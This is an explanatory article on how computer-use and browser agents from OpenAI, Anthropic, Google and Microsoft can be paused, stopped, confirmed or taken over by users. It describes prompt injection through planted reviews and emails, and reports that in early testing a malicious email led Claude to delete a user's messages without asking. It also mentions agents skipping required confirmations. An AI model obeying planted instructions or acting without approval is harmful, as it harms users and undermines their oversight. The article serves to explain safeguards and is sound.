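# Pause, confirmation and takeover controls in computer-use and browser agents

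## How computer-use agents act and where a person can step in

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the pointer, clicking and typing. A browser agent does the same, but only in web pages. A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as filling out a form or ordering groceries, and the agent carries it out in many small actions. OpenAI released one such agent, Operator, in January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented it as a research preview with its own browser, and OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT that July. Anthropic offers similar functions with its Claude models.

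Computer-use agents act on real online shops, mailboxes and accounts, and they make mistakes, so their makers include controls that let a person pause, stop, approve or take over the work. How much a control can do depends on which part of the agent it affects.

### The loop

A computer-use agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model. The model reads text and images and produces text, including structured requests such as a click at a given point on the screen, but it cannot move a pointer itself. The harness takes the screenshots, carries out the model's actions and enforces permissions. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, as of October 2026, the developer's application likewise runs every click that Claude requests.

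The model and the harness work in a cycle, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The harness sends the model a screenshot along with the task and the history so far. The model reasons about what the screen shows and returns an action. The harness carries it out, takes a new screenshot and sends that back. Each round is called a step, and the steps repeat until the model answers without requesting an action or the harness reaches a limit. That limit is ten rounds in Anthropic's sample program and twenty responses in OpenAI's.

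Suppose a person asks an agent to buy grey running shoes in size 42 from an online shop for at most 100 euros. The first screenshot shows the shop's home page. The model returns a click on the search field, the harness performs it, and the next screenshot shows a cursor in the field. The model then returns the words to type. Some steps later, the agent has put a pair in the basket, filled in the delivery address and reached a page with a "Place order" button. Most mistakes up to this point do little harm, because the person can still empty the basket. Clicking the button sends a request to the shop's server. The action's commit point is the moment the server accepts the order, because stopping the agent after that no longer prevents the purchase.

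One errand can have several commit points, and some come earlier than a user might expect. As of November 2026, OpenAI's integration guide for developers counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, and sensitive data includes contact information. By that definition, an agent that has typed in the delivery address has already transmitted it, even if no one has pressed a button.

Current agents often take more than one action per step. Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot request in a single response. The harness then runs this batch in order and skips the rest if one action fails. OpenAI's corresponding tool also returns an ordered list of actions. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommended in November 2026 that the model write a short program for the harness to run, which can contain loops and conditions. An agent can therefore do a lot before the model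 sees the screen again. A batch might choose the shoe size, click "Add to basket" and open the checkout, and a script might also place the order. For this reason, Anthropic tells developers who want human approval to check before each action in a batch, and OpenAI tells them to halt a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. With scripts, the check has to be in the functions that the script calls.

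The "completed" label on a requested action in OpenAI's interface is easy to misread. It means that the model has finished writing the request, but the application still has to execute it. Most of the controls work between these two steps, when the harness can hold back the action the model has chosen.

### Who starts a control

The user initiates some controls. A pause halts the work so that the same task can resume from the same point, while a stop ends the run. In a takeover, the user operates the browser or computer and the agent waits until a handback returns control to it. The user can also send a new instruction without halting the agent. For example, if the buyer sees the agent browsing children's shoes, they can type that the size is an adult one. When ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, launched in July 2025, a user could redirect it mid-task, pause it, take over its browser,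 or stop it and keep the partial results, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

The harness has to do more to support pausing and handing back control than to support stopping. The conversation record is separate from the browser state, as OpenAI warns developers, and continuing the conversation does not restore a closed session or a lost login. If the browser session expires during a pause, the shoe buyer may return to an empty basket. A takeover can also leave gaps in the model's information. Operator took no screenshots of what the user entered during a takeover. This protects a card number, but the model then has to infer from the next screenshot what the person did.

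In other controls, the agent asks the person to confirm a consequential action immediately before taking it, or to take over. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and to ask the person to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors). ChatGPT agent still paused at logins and prompted the user to take control, according to OpenAI's help page as of September 2026.

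For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI sorts actions into three levels in the November 2026 guide:

- The person must do it: the final step of changing a password, or bypassing a browser's security warning.
- The agent must ask each time: financial transactions, deletions, messages sent in the user's name, and CAPTCHAs.
- Permission in the original request is enough: logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading a file, accepting a browser's permission prompt.

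The shoe buyer who wrote "log in and order them" would thus face no question at the login and one question at the payment.

Permission to use a website or app is separate from approval for a specific action there. OpenAI calls this permission website access, and a user who grants it for the shoe shop has not yet approved a purchase.

When confirmation depends on the model's judgement, the agent requests it only if the model classifies the action as needing it. If the model misclassifies a "Continue" button that places an order as harmless, the agent clicks it without asking the buyer. A harness can instead check each action against a rule and request confirmation whenever the rule applies, regardless of the model's judgement. The person may see the same dialog in both cases, but the rule-based check still works when the model misjudges an action, provided the rule covers that action. OpenAI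 tells developers that instructions to the model complement such checks but do not replace them.

The system can also pause a task when neither the user nor the agent has asked it to. Operator ran a second model that monitored the screen and could pause the task when something looked suspicious. Its main target was prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a page so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. For example, a fake product review might contain an instruction to ship the user's order to a different address. OpenAI's watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user is inactive or leaves the page. It began with Operator, on sites such as email and financial services. Unlike a confirmation, which asks the user to decide about a particular action, watch mode only tries to make sure that someone is there to make decisions.

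### The stop button and the word "stop"

A stop button acts on the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. When the user presses it, the harness stops passing actions to the browser, regardless of the model's output. The model does not have to process the request, which may never be sent to it.

A person can stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while it is controlling a Mac. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* (the CLI is the command line), pressing Escape anywhere immediately aborts the current action. The software also keeps the key press from reaching the application on the screen. Otherwise, the same key press could dismiss a dialog, which Anthropic says prompt injection might exploit.

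When a user types "stop" into the chat, the harness adds the message to the conversation. The model reads it on its next turn, together with the original task and the screenshots, and has to infer that it should request no further actions. This is often easy, but some messages are ambiguous. "Stop, those are the wrong colour" might mean that the buyer has given up or that the agent should look for another pair. If the user sends the message while the harness is halfway through a batch of actions, the remaining actions run first, unless the developer has programmed the harness to break off. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) insert messages mid-task, after earlier actions have already changed the website, but they test changed requests and not the word "stop" alone.

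A user cannot easily tell which route a product takes. A developer may wire the chat box so that any new message first halts the harness, which makes typing work as a pause followed by an instruction. A control that looks mechanical can also run through the chat. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for delegated tasks, a user can ask in the conversation to take over the cloud browser, and ChatGPT then supplies a link (OpenAI, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, November 2026 version). A user who asks this way would have to wait for the reply before taking control.

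The stop button can stop only what the developer has connected it to. In OpenAI's sample code for running scripts, the application stops waiting after 30 seconds, but OpenAI notes that this limits only the wait, so the environment running the script needs its own way to end it. A stop button that only closed the connection would not end the script either. The harness also cannot take back an order once the shop has accepted it.

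### Three places where an agent runs

What a person can see of the agent, and whether there is a mouse to take from it, depends on where it works.

A remote cloud browser runs on the maker's computers. As of November 2026, the agent in ChatGPT Work keeps going after the user closes the laptop or turns off the phone, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Its browser has its own cookies and logins, so the agent cannot accidentally use an account that is open on the user's machine. The shoe buyer follows progress in a conversation and cannot control the remote browser just by moving their own mouse. To take over, they need a viewer that shows the remote browser and passes clicks to it, and the viewer can fail. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, from August 2026, the reviewer could not take over when asked, because the interface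 had frozen or the login panel had not appeared. Takeover worked better on an iPhone. One review cannot establish a failure rate, but it shows that remote takeover depends on a working viewer.

When an agent works in the user's own browser, the user can watch its tabs directly and can sometimes take over just by clicking in the page. The agent also has access to every account the user is signed in to. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the June 2026 guide to the company's Codex app, warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the account holder's own. It advises people who want to keep browsing while Codex works to give it a different browser. OpenAI also applied the attention rule in Atlas, a browser it built around ChatGPT. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI, the Atlas agent paused on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI scheduled Atlas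 to stop working on 9 August 2026 and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a ChatGPT tool for Chrome.

An agent on the user's desktop can reach whole applications, and it may need the pointer at the same time as the user. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, as of November 2026, Claude's desktop assistant works in background windows by default on recent versions of macOS. It leaves the pointer and keyboard alone and generally waits while the user is typing. The user can instead choose "Full control", which lets Claude take over the screen. Working in the background avoids conflict over the pointer, but it probably also makes the agent easier to forget, since its windows may lie behind the ones the person is using. Anthropic states that no sandbox (a sealed-off environment) separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude Code, also on macOS, instead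 hides other applications while it works and shows a notice that Escape will stop it.

Codex departs furthest from the assumption that a person is watching. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes a mode in which the agent works on a locked Mac. The software covers every display while the desktop is temporarily unlocked, so nobody at the machine can watch. If it detects local keyboard or pointer input, it locks the Mac again and will not unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it manually. Using the mouse therefore makes the system stop the agent, whereas on an ordinary desktop it would begin a takeover.

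An agent may also act in more than one place during a single task. In Cowork, Claude first tries a direct connection to a service such as Gmail, then a browser, and operates the screen only if neither works. While Claude uses a direct connection, the user may have no pointer to watch.

In the shoe example, the buyer notices the wrong size and presses stop half a second after the agent has clicked "Place order". The click is now an action in flight, meaning the harness has sent it but its effect is not yet complete. Whether the buyer ends up with the shoes depends on what the stop does to an action in flight and whether the shop's server has accepted the order. It is also uncertain how often people use these controls and whether they use them in time, since a buyer may approve an order without reading it, or start the task and go to lunch.

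## OpenAI's controls, from Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI has offered three browser agents that run on its own servers: Operator, ChatGPT agent and, since the summer of 2026, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. All three let the user take over the browser and ask for approval of consequential actions such as payments. The largest change is that the cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer, whereas Operator and ChatGPT agent paused on sensitive sites when nobody was watching. OpenAI also lets ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, operate the user's own desktop under separate permissions.

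### Operator

Takeover mode in Operator let users rescue a task when the agent got stuck. It also let them enter secrets without exposing them to the model, because OpenAI did not screenshot what the user entered. If the shoe shop requires an account, for example, the buyer types the password into the remote browser and hands control back. The model's next screenshot shows a page that is already signed in, so the agent can use the account without the model ever receiving the password.

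OpenAI trained Operator to decline some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as deciding on a job application. Like a confirmation that depends on the model, this works only if the agent recognises that a task is one it should decline.

Watch mode paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user was inactive or left the page. It was meant to let users catch mistakes as they happened. A confirmation shows only the actions the agent asks about, but a user watching the browser can also notice that the agent has opened the wrong message or is typing into the wrong field.

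### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the agent, gives the most detailed description of watch mode. The mode turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run.

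If the shoe buyer's agent opened their webmail to look for a discount code, the buyer therefore had to keep watching after it returned to the shop, whereas they could have left if it had gone straight there. The requirement probably continued because the private text the agent had read in the mailbox stayed in its conversation record, and an instruction planted on a later page could be used to extract it.

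OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against prompt injection, harmful requests and the agent's own mistakes, including failing to ask for confirmation when it should. If the agent was about to send an email without asking, a user who was watching might notice a wrong address and stop it. But inactivity and navigation are only indirect signs of whether a user is paying attention. Someone could keep the conversation open and move the mouse now and then without reading anything.

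OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users. In the system card, it wrote that it might revisit watch mode as it improved other safeguards and learned from use.

The agent narrated its work on the screen, and users could ask for a progress summary during a long task. If they interrupted with a new instruction, the agent was meant to continue without losing its earlier progress. Answering the agent's questions and completing logins did not count towards the monthly message limit, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, so a subscriber with 40 messages a month did not need to avoid confirmations to save messages.

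ChatGPT Agent could in some cases continue when the user didn't respond to its request for feedback, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, an outside summary of the product's controls. But the entry lists checking out a shopping basket among the tasks that required the user's input. An agent shopping for shoes might therefore have chosen a colour while the user was away, but it should not have bought the shoes without the user's input.

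To take over, the user opened a menu and selected "Take over browser". After the handback, the agent tried to resume the workflow from its state before the takeover. OpenAI warned that this could fail and that the agent might then have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again. The user might, for example, have left the browser on a different page from the one where the agent stopped. A buyer who had changed the basket during a takeover would have had good reason to check it again before approving the payment.

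OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. As of September 2026, its help page opens with a notice that the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. The old instructions, including those on logins, takeover and watch mode, remain below the notice in the present tense, although they describe the withdrawn product.

### The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, can use connected apps such as a mailbox or calendar as well as the cloud browser, and ChatGPT chooses between them. In July, OpenAI said that the browser worked only on public pages and that the task stopped if a site required a login or payment. On 25 August, OpenAI added support for signed-in websites for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

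Users no longer have to operate the whole browser to sign in. As of November 2026, ChatGPT pauses at a supported login page and shows a secure sign-in form. Before the form appears, another model checks the request and where the credentials will go for signs of phishing. The user can also check the web address, preview the login form and inspect the live website. OpenAI says that the username and password go directly to the remote browser, that the model cannot see them, and that ChatGPT does not store them. After the user enters any required security code, the agent can continue in the signed-in session.

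The session stays open for later tasks until it expires, which saves the user from logging in again but removes a point at which the agent would have had to stop. If the buyer asks for another pair of shoes the following week, the agent may enter the account without asking the user to sign in. A user who wants that pause back can clear the site's data in the settings, which signs the browser out.

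Website access has three settings. Under "Always ask", the default, ChatGPT requests permission before it visits a new website. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" permits every website, and OpenAI recommends against it. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT might catch a misspelled copy of the shoe shop's address, but checking the address alone would not reveal a malicious instruction in a customer review on the real site.

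None of these settings removes the separate confirmation, given in the chat, for consequential actions. OpenAI defines these as actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment, such as a payment or booking. In its August release notes, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would always ask for approval, but on the help page it says only that ChatGPT is designed to ask. The help page's wording is the safer guide, because in OpenAI's own 2025 tests ChatGPT agent sometimes did not ask when it should have.

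ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the conversation, so the user may decide based on its description rather than the checkout page. If ChatGPT has misread the delivery date or chosen the wrong size, its summary may contain the same error. OpenAI advises users to check web addresses and screenshots as well as the confirmation request. This takes more effort for someone who is busy and using a phone than for someone who already has the browser open.

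ChatGPT now uses takeover mainly when it gets stuck, asking the user to take control on a phone or computer. Users who want control sooner can ask for the takeover link. OpenAI warns that some sites block automated browsers and that users may have to complete the last step of a transaction themselves.

Users' privacy during a takeover is less clear than it was. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI promised not to capture screenshots while the user controlled the browser. For the cloud browser, OpenAI's help page gives an assurance about the username and password entered in the secure form, but not about everything a user types during a takeover. OpenAI may still avoid capturing screenshots during a takeover, but a buyer who enters a card number by hand cannot rely on the promise made for the older product.

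### Whether watch mode survives

OpenAI does not list the user's absence as a reason for the cloud browser to pause, and its help page does not mention watch mode.

This does not show that OpenAI removed watch mode. It only ever applied in sensitive contexts, so OpenAI could keep such a rule for banks while letting other tasks run unattended, and a general help page might omit it. OpenAI's release notes from late June to the end of October 2026 do not announce its removal or mention watch mode at all.

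OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, from June 2026, contains the most recent description of such a rule in a product that was still available at the time. Atlas also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent did not use existing cookies and could not enter the user's accounts without specific approval. Users could also write their own approval checkpoints into the agent's instructions, but these work only if the model follows them.

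OpenAI has also carried out the Atlas shutdown it had scheduled for August. As of November 2026, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* lists the browser as retired and without further updates, so its agent mode is no longer a current option. Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, all now withdrawn, each had a documented rule that the user be present on certain sites. It is unclear whether the cloud browser applies a similar rule to some sites.

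When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced extra monitoring for cases in which an agent may have misinterpreted the user's instructions. If the monitoring finds a possible case, OpenAI may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide how to proceed. This monitoring can halt an unattended task only if it detects the problem, whereas watch mode paused because the user was absent, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

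Other new functions can run while the user is away. Since August 2026, some subscribers have been able to have ChatGPT Work start a task when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel. Actions that require approval wait until the user reviews them. In late September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that have their own cloud computers and keep working between conversations. The user connects apps and defines what the dot can do on its own. Pausing the agent whenever the user leaves the conversation would be hard to combine with tasks that start when no conversation is open.

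Without watch mode, the user depends more on the confirmations. A confirmation still protects someone who is away, because the task waits for the answer. The buyer can come back from lunch, see the wrong size in the request and refuse the payment. But if ChatGPT wrongly treats an action as harmless, such as entering the buyer's address into a form on the wrong site, it goes ahead without asking, and a user who is away won't notice. Watch mode gave the user a chance to catch such a mistake, but it made them sit through the task they had wanted to delegate.

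### Desktop use in ChatGPT and Codex

In July 2026, OpenAI combined ordinary chat, Work and Codex in one desktop app for macOS and Windows. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, as of August 2026, the app's users can choose the Computer, Browser or Chrome plugin. The choice determines which accounts the agent can reach and how easily the user can follow its work.

| Where ChatGPT works | Accounts it can use | What the user can see |
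|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser | Those signed in to the remote browser | Progress in the conversation, and the browser itself through a link |
| Browser, built into the desktop app | Those signed in to that browser | The same page as ChatGPT |
| Chrome | Those signed in to the user's own Chrome | Pages in the user's own browser |
| Computer | Those signed in to the permitted apps | The apps on the user's desktop |

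The built-in browser comes closest to the conditions of watch mode because the user and ChatGPT see the same page, although the controls OpenAI describes do not require the user to keep watching. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* said that ChatGPT asked before using a new website, unless the user had chosen a more permissive setting. It could also wait while the user signed in, and might ask before saving a file.

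For desktop apps, users grant permission app by app. Under the Codex rules of May 2026, the agent could see and operate only the apps that the user had allowed, and it asked during the task before using a new one. If the user chose "Always allow", the agent could use that app in future without asking, until the user removed it from a list in the settings. This permission is broad, because allowing a mail program lets the agent both read messages and press "Send". OpenAI stated only that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions.

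Regardless of the user's choices, Codex could not automate terminal apps or its own app, because the agent could have used them to bypass its security policies. It also could not authenticate as an administrator or approve macOS security and privacy prompts. The user could stop the task or take over the computer at any time. OpenAI advised users to cancel the task if Codex started working in the wrong window, and to stay present for payment, account and security settings. The advice to stay present resembles watch mode, but OpenAI described no automatic pause to enforce it.

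Permissions can be narrower when ChatGPT connects directly to an app. With the Apple Messages plugin, which OpenAI added in August 2026, the user by default approves the message and its recipients before ChatGPT sends it, a check that permission for the whole app would not provide.

#### A background cursor on macOS, the whole screen on Windows

OpenAI introduced desktop control on the Mac in April 2026. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes it as operating the computer alongside the user. Codex had its own cursors, and MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* reported that it could work in several Mac apps without bringing their windows to the front. The user kept the ordinary pointer and could continue working elsewhere.

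Users could not comfortably share an app with the agent, however. Codex takes control of the app it is operating, according to OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* (June 2026). OpenAI also advised users not to run two tasks in the same app, because Codex could lose track of the current window. A user clicking in the agent's window could presumably cause the same confusion.

OpenAI brought desktop control to Windows at the end of May 2026 (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*). According to Vaughan's *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026), the agent worked in the foreground and relied on capturing the visible screen. It therefore occupied the whole desktop session, and the user could not do other work on the machine during the task. Vaughan is an outside writer, and this account dates from June, so OpenAI may have changed the design since.

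The Windows design makes the agent hard to overlook, but the user is likely to leave the computer while it works. Vaughan describes remote control as the intended way of working, with the user starting a task and then monitoring and steering it from a phone or a second computer. Since 25 June 2026, OpenAI has offered this remote control for Mac and Windows machines on all ChatGPT plans. The user can approve actions from the phone, so they can respond to a confirmation request away from the computer as long as they have the phone with them.

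#### Use of a locked Mac

Codex could work on a locked Mac only if the user had enabled this in the settings, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's Codex guide. Enabling it installed an add-on to the macOS unlocking process. The user could then start a task from a connected device. When Codex needed an app, the software checked that the unlock request belonged to an active, trusted task, then briefly unlocked the desktop behind a cover. Other programs could not unlock the computer this way.

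Any key press or pointer movement at the Mac locked it again. A picture in MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) shows the cover with a notice that Codex is using the Mac and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock. Someone at the machine can therefore interrupt the agent without knowing a special shortcut, and because the Mac locks, doing so does not give a passer-by access to the desktop.

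OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* list remote locked use among the updates of 21 May 2026, but OpenAI's June guide to using a computer with Codex warns that activity will stop if the Mac locks during a task. That warning probably describes Codex without the optional setting. A version of the main Codex guide from 7 June omits the section on locked use, but this does not show that OpenAI withdrew the feature. OpenAI's documentation confirms the relocking rule as of late May 2026, and users who plan to rely on it can check whether the option still appears in the Computer Use settings.

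## The controls of Anthropic, Google and other makers

The makers disagree about whether the agent or the buyer should place an order. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, and Google's agent is meant to leave the final click to the buyer. Microsoft's agent asks for the buyer's attention at payment, while Amazon advertises its agent for the whole checkout, including payment. The makers also differ in how fully they explain pausing an agent and handing back control.

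### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension with which Claude works in the user's own Chrome browser. Subscribers can use it from a side panel in the browser, from Cowork or from Claude Code. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user can choose between three modes:

- "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting": Claude asks for approval before it acts.
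- "Automatically approve": Claude works without asking about every step, and an automatic check reviews each action before it runs.
- "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking": Claude does not pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

"Automatically approve" is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a Cowork session. If the user switches to another mode, the panel keeps that choice for later sessions. The guide gives no default for the older "classic" panel, the Cowork app or Claude Code.

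A subscriber's panel depends on the plan, and Anthropic's pages differ on whether Pro has the newer one yet. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, also from November 2026, lists it for Max, Ultra and Team subscribers, with Pro to follow within weeks. The permissions guide makes no exception for Pro.

The panel also determines what "Manually approve" means. In the classic panel, Claude writes a plan that names the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently and asks again only before sensitive actions or before departing from the plan. In the newer panel, Claude makes no plan and asks before each action. The user can answer "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". A buyer who expects another twenty clicks at the shoe shop may well choose "Allow all for this website", and Claude then stops asking about ordinary clicks there.

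In "Automatically approve", the check looks for signs of prompt injection or data leaks, among other risks. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking before each step. Like a confirmation, the check takes effect before the action, but it looks for danger, not for mistakes such as ordering the wrong shoe size. For work that involves money, important files or messages in the user's name, Anthropic recommends watching closely or considering "Manually approve", which users of the newer panel have to remember to switch to.

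#### What still prompts, and what Claude may not do

According to the permissions guide, Claude needs the user's explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations, enter potentially sensitive information into websites, or permanently delete files or messages. On some websites, Claude asks before every action until the user chooses "Always allow actions on this site". Even then, it asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. Claude also asks before opening financial sites.

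These rules seem to conflict with "Skip all approvals", in which Claude supposedly never pauses to ask. Anthropic may mean that the mode removes only the routine questions and keeps the four exceptions. But Anthropic does not explain what enforces the exceptions in a mode without automatic checks. If they depend on the model's own judgement, Claude may fail to recognize one, so a user in this mode cannot be sure that Claude will ask before emptying the trash.

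Anthropic prohibits some actions even if the user permits them. These include making purchases and other financial transactions, creating accounts, handling card or identity data, and downloading files from untrusted sources. The shoe buyer must therefore place the order themselves, which is easy because the basket is already open in their own browser.

Anthropic's permissions guide allows Claude to enter sensitive data with the user's permission, but its safety guide lists this as a prohibited action. For logins, users can connect the password manager 1Password, which fills in the password without passing it to Claude.

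#### Changes since the pilot

Anthropic began testing the extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. At that time, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Claude asked users for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could also opt into an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

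Anthropic has since tightened some rules and loosened others. It now prohibits purchases, which used to require confirmation. Claude probably still asks before sharing personal data, since this would count as entering sensitive information. Publishing is no longer listed among the actions that need permission in every mode, so in "Automatically approve" Claude might post a review of the shoes without asking if the check finds nothing unsafe. Anthropic blocked financial sites in the pilot, but Claude can now open them with permission.

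The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* still prohibited permanent deletions, but by November Claude could carry them out with explicit permission. In Anthropic's early testing, a malicious email had led Claude to delete a user's messages without asking. Anthropic reported that newer defences stopped that attack. If a similar attack got through today, the user might still see a permission request, but would have to recognise that something was wrong with it to prevent the deletion.

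Anthropic tells users to stop the task immediately if Claude starts visiting unexpected websites or asking for sensitive information. Neither guide names a button for this, or explains how to pause Claude or hand a page back to it after the user has worked there. By November 2025 Anthropic had also added scheduled tasks, which could presumably start when nobody is watching the browser.

### App permissions on Claude's desktop

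When Claude operates the desktop, the user grants access app by app, much as in OpenAI's Codex. As of November 2026, Anthropic blocks some sensitive apps by default, such as trading and cryptocurrency platforms. Users can add other apps to a blocklist, and the software then blocks Claude's requests to use them. Anthropic advises against allowing banking, healthcare or government apps but lets the user decide.

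This permission has a limit, because one app can open another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email, and the link may open in Chrome even if the user has never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening, because Claude has permission to click in the mail program and the computer handles the link as it would for any other click.

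This is often harmless, but sometimes just opening a page has serious consequences. The shoe shop's email might contain a link that cancels the order as soon as someone opens it. Claude could click the link without seeing the page that confirms the cancellation, and a user working in another window might not notice either.

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, modifying or deleting files, and handling sensitive data in the apps it is allowed to use. Anthropic warns that Claude may occasionally do these things anyway, so refusing it access to an app is a stronger protection than relying on this training.

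The user can stop Claude at any point, but Anthropic also presents desktop use as a way to get work done while away from the computer. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), the March launch announcement, suggests that Claude could prepare a morning briefing while the user is on the train. The user can assign the task from a phone, as long as the computer stays awake and the Claude app is running. Claude still asks before it uses a new app, so a task that unexpectedly needs one would presumably have to wait for an answer. The announcement does not explain whether the user can answer from the phone.

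### Gemini in Chrome

Google's browser agent, auto browse, works in a tab of the user's own Chrome. The agent acts on the user's computer while the model runs in the cloud, 9to5Google (2026) reported in January.

According to the July 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task" before Gemini begins. An icon marks the tab where Gemini is working, and Chrome notifies the user when a step needs them.

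The user takes control by clicking "Take over task" on that tab and hands the task back by clicking "Resume" or "Give back task" in the Gemini chat. Clicking "Stop" in the chat or closing the tab ends the task. Google describes no separate pause button, so a buyer who wants to check the basket would take over the task and then give it back.

Gemini can also ask for help. According to Google, it may ask the user to take over for the final step of a financial transaction, for accepting terms of service and for creating an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it:

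- sends communications or schedules events
- modifies the user's data
- submits web forms
- opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data.

The user does not need to take over for a login if they allow Google Password Manager to sign in. Google says the password manager does not share passwords with Gemini. The user can withdraw this permission for each site.

9to5Google reported at launch that Gemini required the user to press the buy or post button. But Google's launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*, described Gemini as designed either to ask for confirmation or to have the user complete such steps. Google's help page lists completing a purchase without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. A buyer can therefore expect a request at payment, but it isn't guaranteed. Gemini can also mistakenly ask the user to take over a step that it could have done itself.

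Google calls monitoring the most important way to reduce the risks. But users can visit other sites while auto browse works, and Gemini can run a limited number of tasks at once. Someone who relies on the notifications will return only for the steps that Gemini recognises as needing attention.

#### Confirmation requests for developers

Developers can also build their own agents with Gemini. As of September 2026, Google can attach a safety decision to an action that the model proposes. An internal safety system classifies the action as allowed, blocked or requiring confirmation. Its policies cover payments, sensitive records, communications, new accounts, changes to files and data, privacy prompts and legal agreements. Developers can switch some policies off, but Google warns that the system may still require confirmation in some cases.

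The developer has to turn the decision into a question for the user. If the user agrees, the program carries out the action and includes an acknowledgement in the result it returns to Google. The program sets this value itself, so it does not prove that anyone was asked. In Google's sample code, the function for requesting confirmation prints the reason and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the agent would go ahead with these actions without the user's approval.

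The developer also decides what happens when the user refuses an action. According to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, the application might send feedback to the model or end the interaction. If the interface offers only "yes" and "no", a buyer who refuses a payment can't indicate whether the agent should correct the order because the size is wrong or stop because they have changed their mind.

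Google's example of a takeover tool, `yield_to_user`, lets the model return control to the user with a reason. The developer still has to provide a way for the user to operate the browser.

Google also suggests instructing the model to fill in all the necessary information and ask for confirmation just before the final, irreversible action. This works well for a payment but may be too late for a delivery address, which, by OpenAI's definition, the agent has already transmitted by filling it in.

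### Copilot in Edge

Browse with Copilot, Microsoft's agent in the Edge browser, barely distinguishes a stop from a takeover. As of November 2026, Microsoft tells users in *Browse with Copilot in Microsoft Edge* that they can interrupt or take control at any time. When they stop the task, they regain control, and Copilot takes no more screenshots until they restart the task. A user can type a card number into the page during the stop without Copilot recording it, but the next screenshot might include the number if it is still visible when the task restarts.

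Copilot asks for the user's "attention and supervision" before actions such as making a purchase or booking, sending an email or removing a calendar entry. Microsoft does not say whether the user must always press a button before Copilot continues. On higher-risk sites, such as banking and email, Copilot asks the user to monitor the work or take control. This resembles OpenAI's watch mode, but Microsoft does not mention a pause if the user leaves the page.

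Copilot cannot use passwords or payment details saved in Edge, but its access to cookies lets it into any account where the user is already signed in. Microsoft suggests that people who want to avoid this use a new browser profile.

A workplace version of Microsoft's Copilot agent in Edge was in limited preview as of December 2026. In *Using Microsoft Copilot in Edge at work*, Microsoft says users can pause or interrupt the agent at any time and that Copilot asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. The organisation's administrator, rather than the user, chooses which sites Copilot may use.

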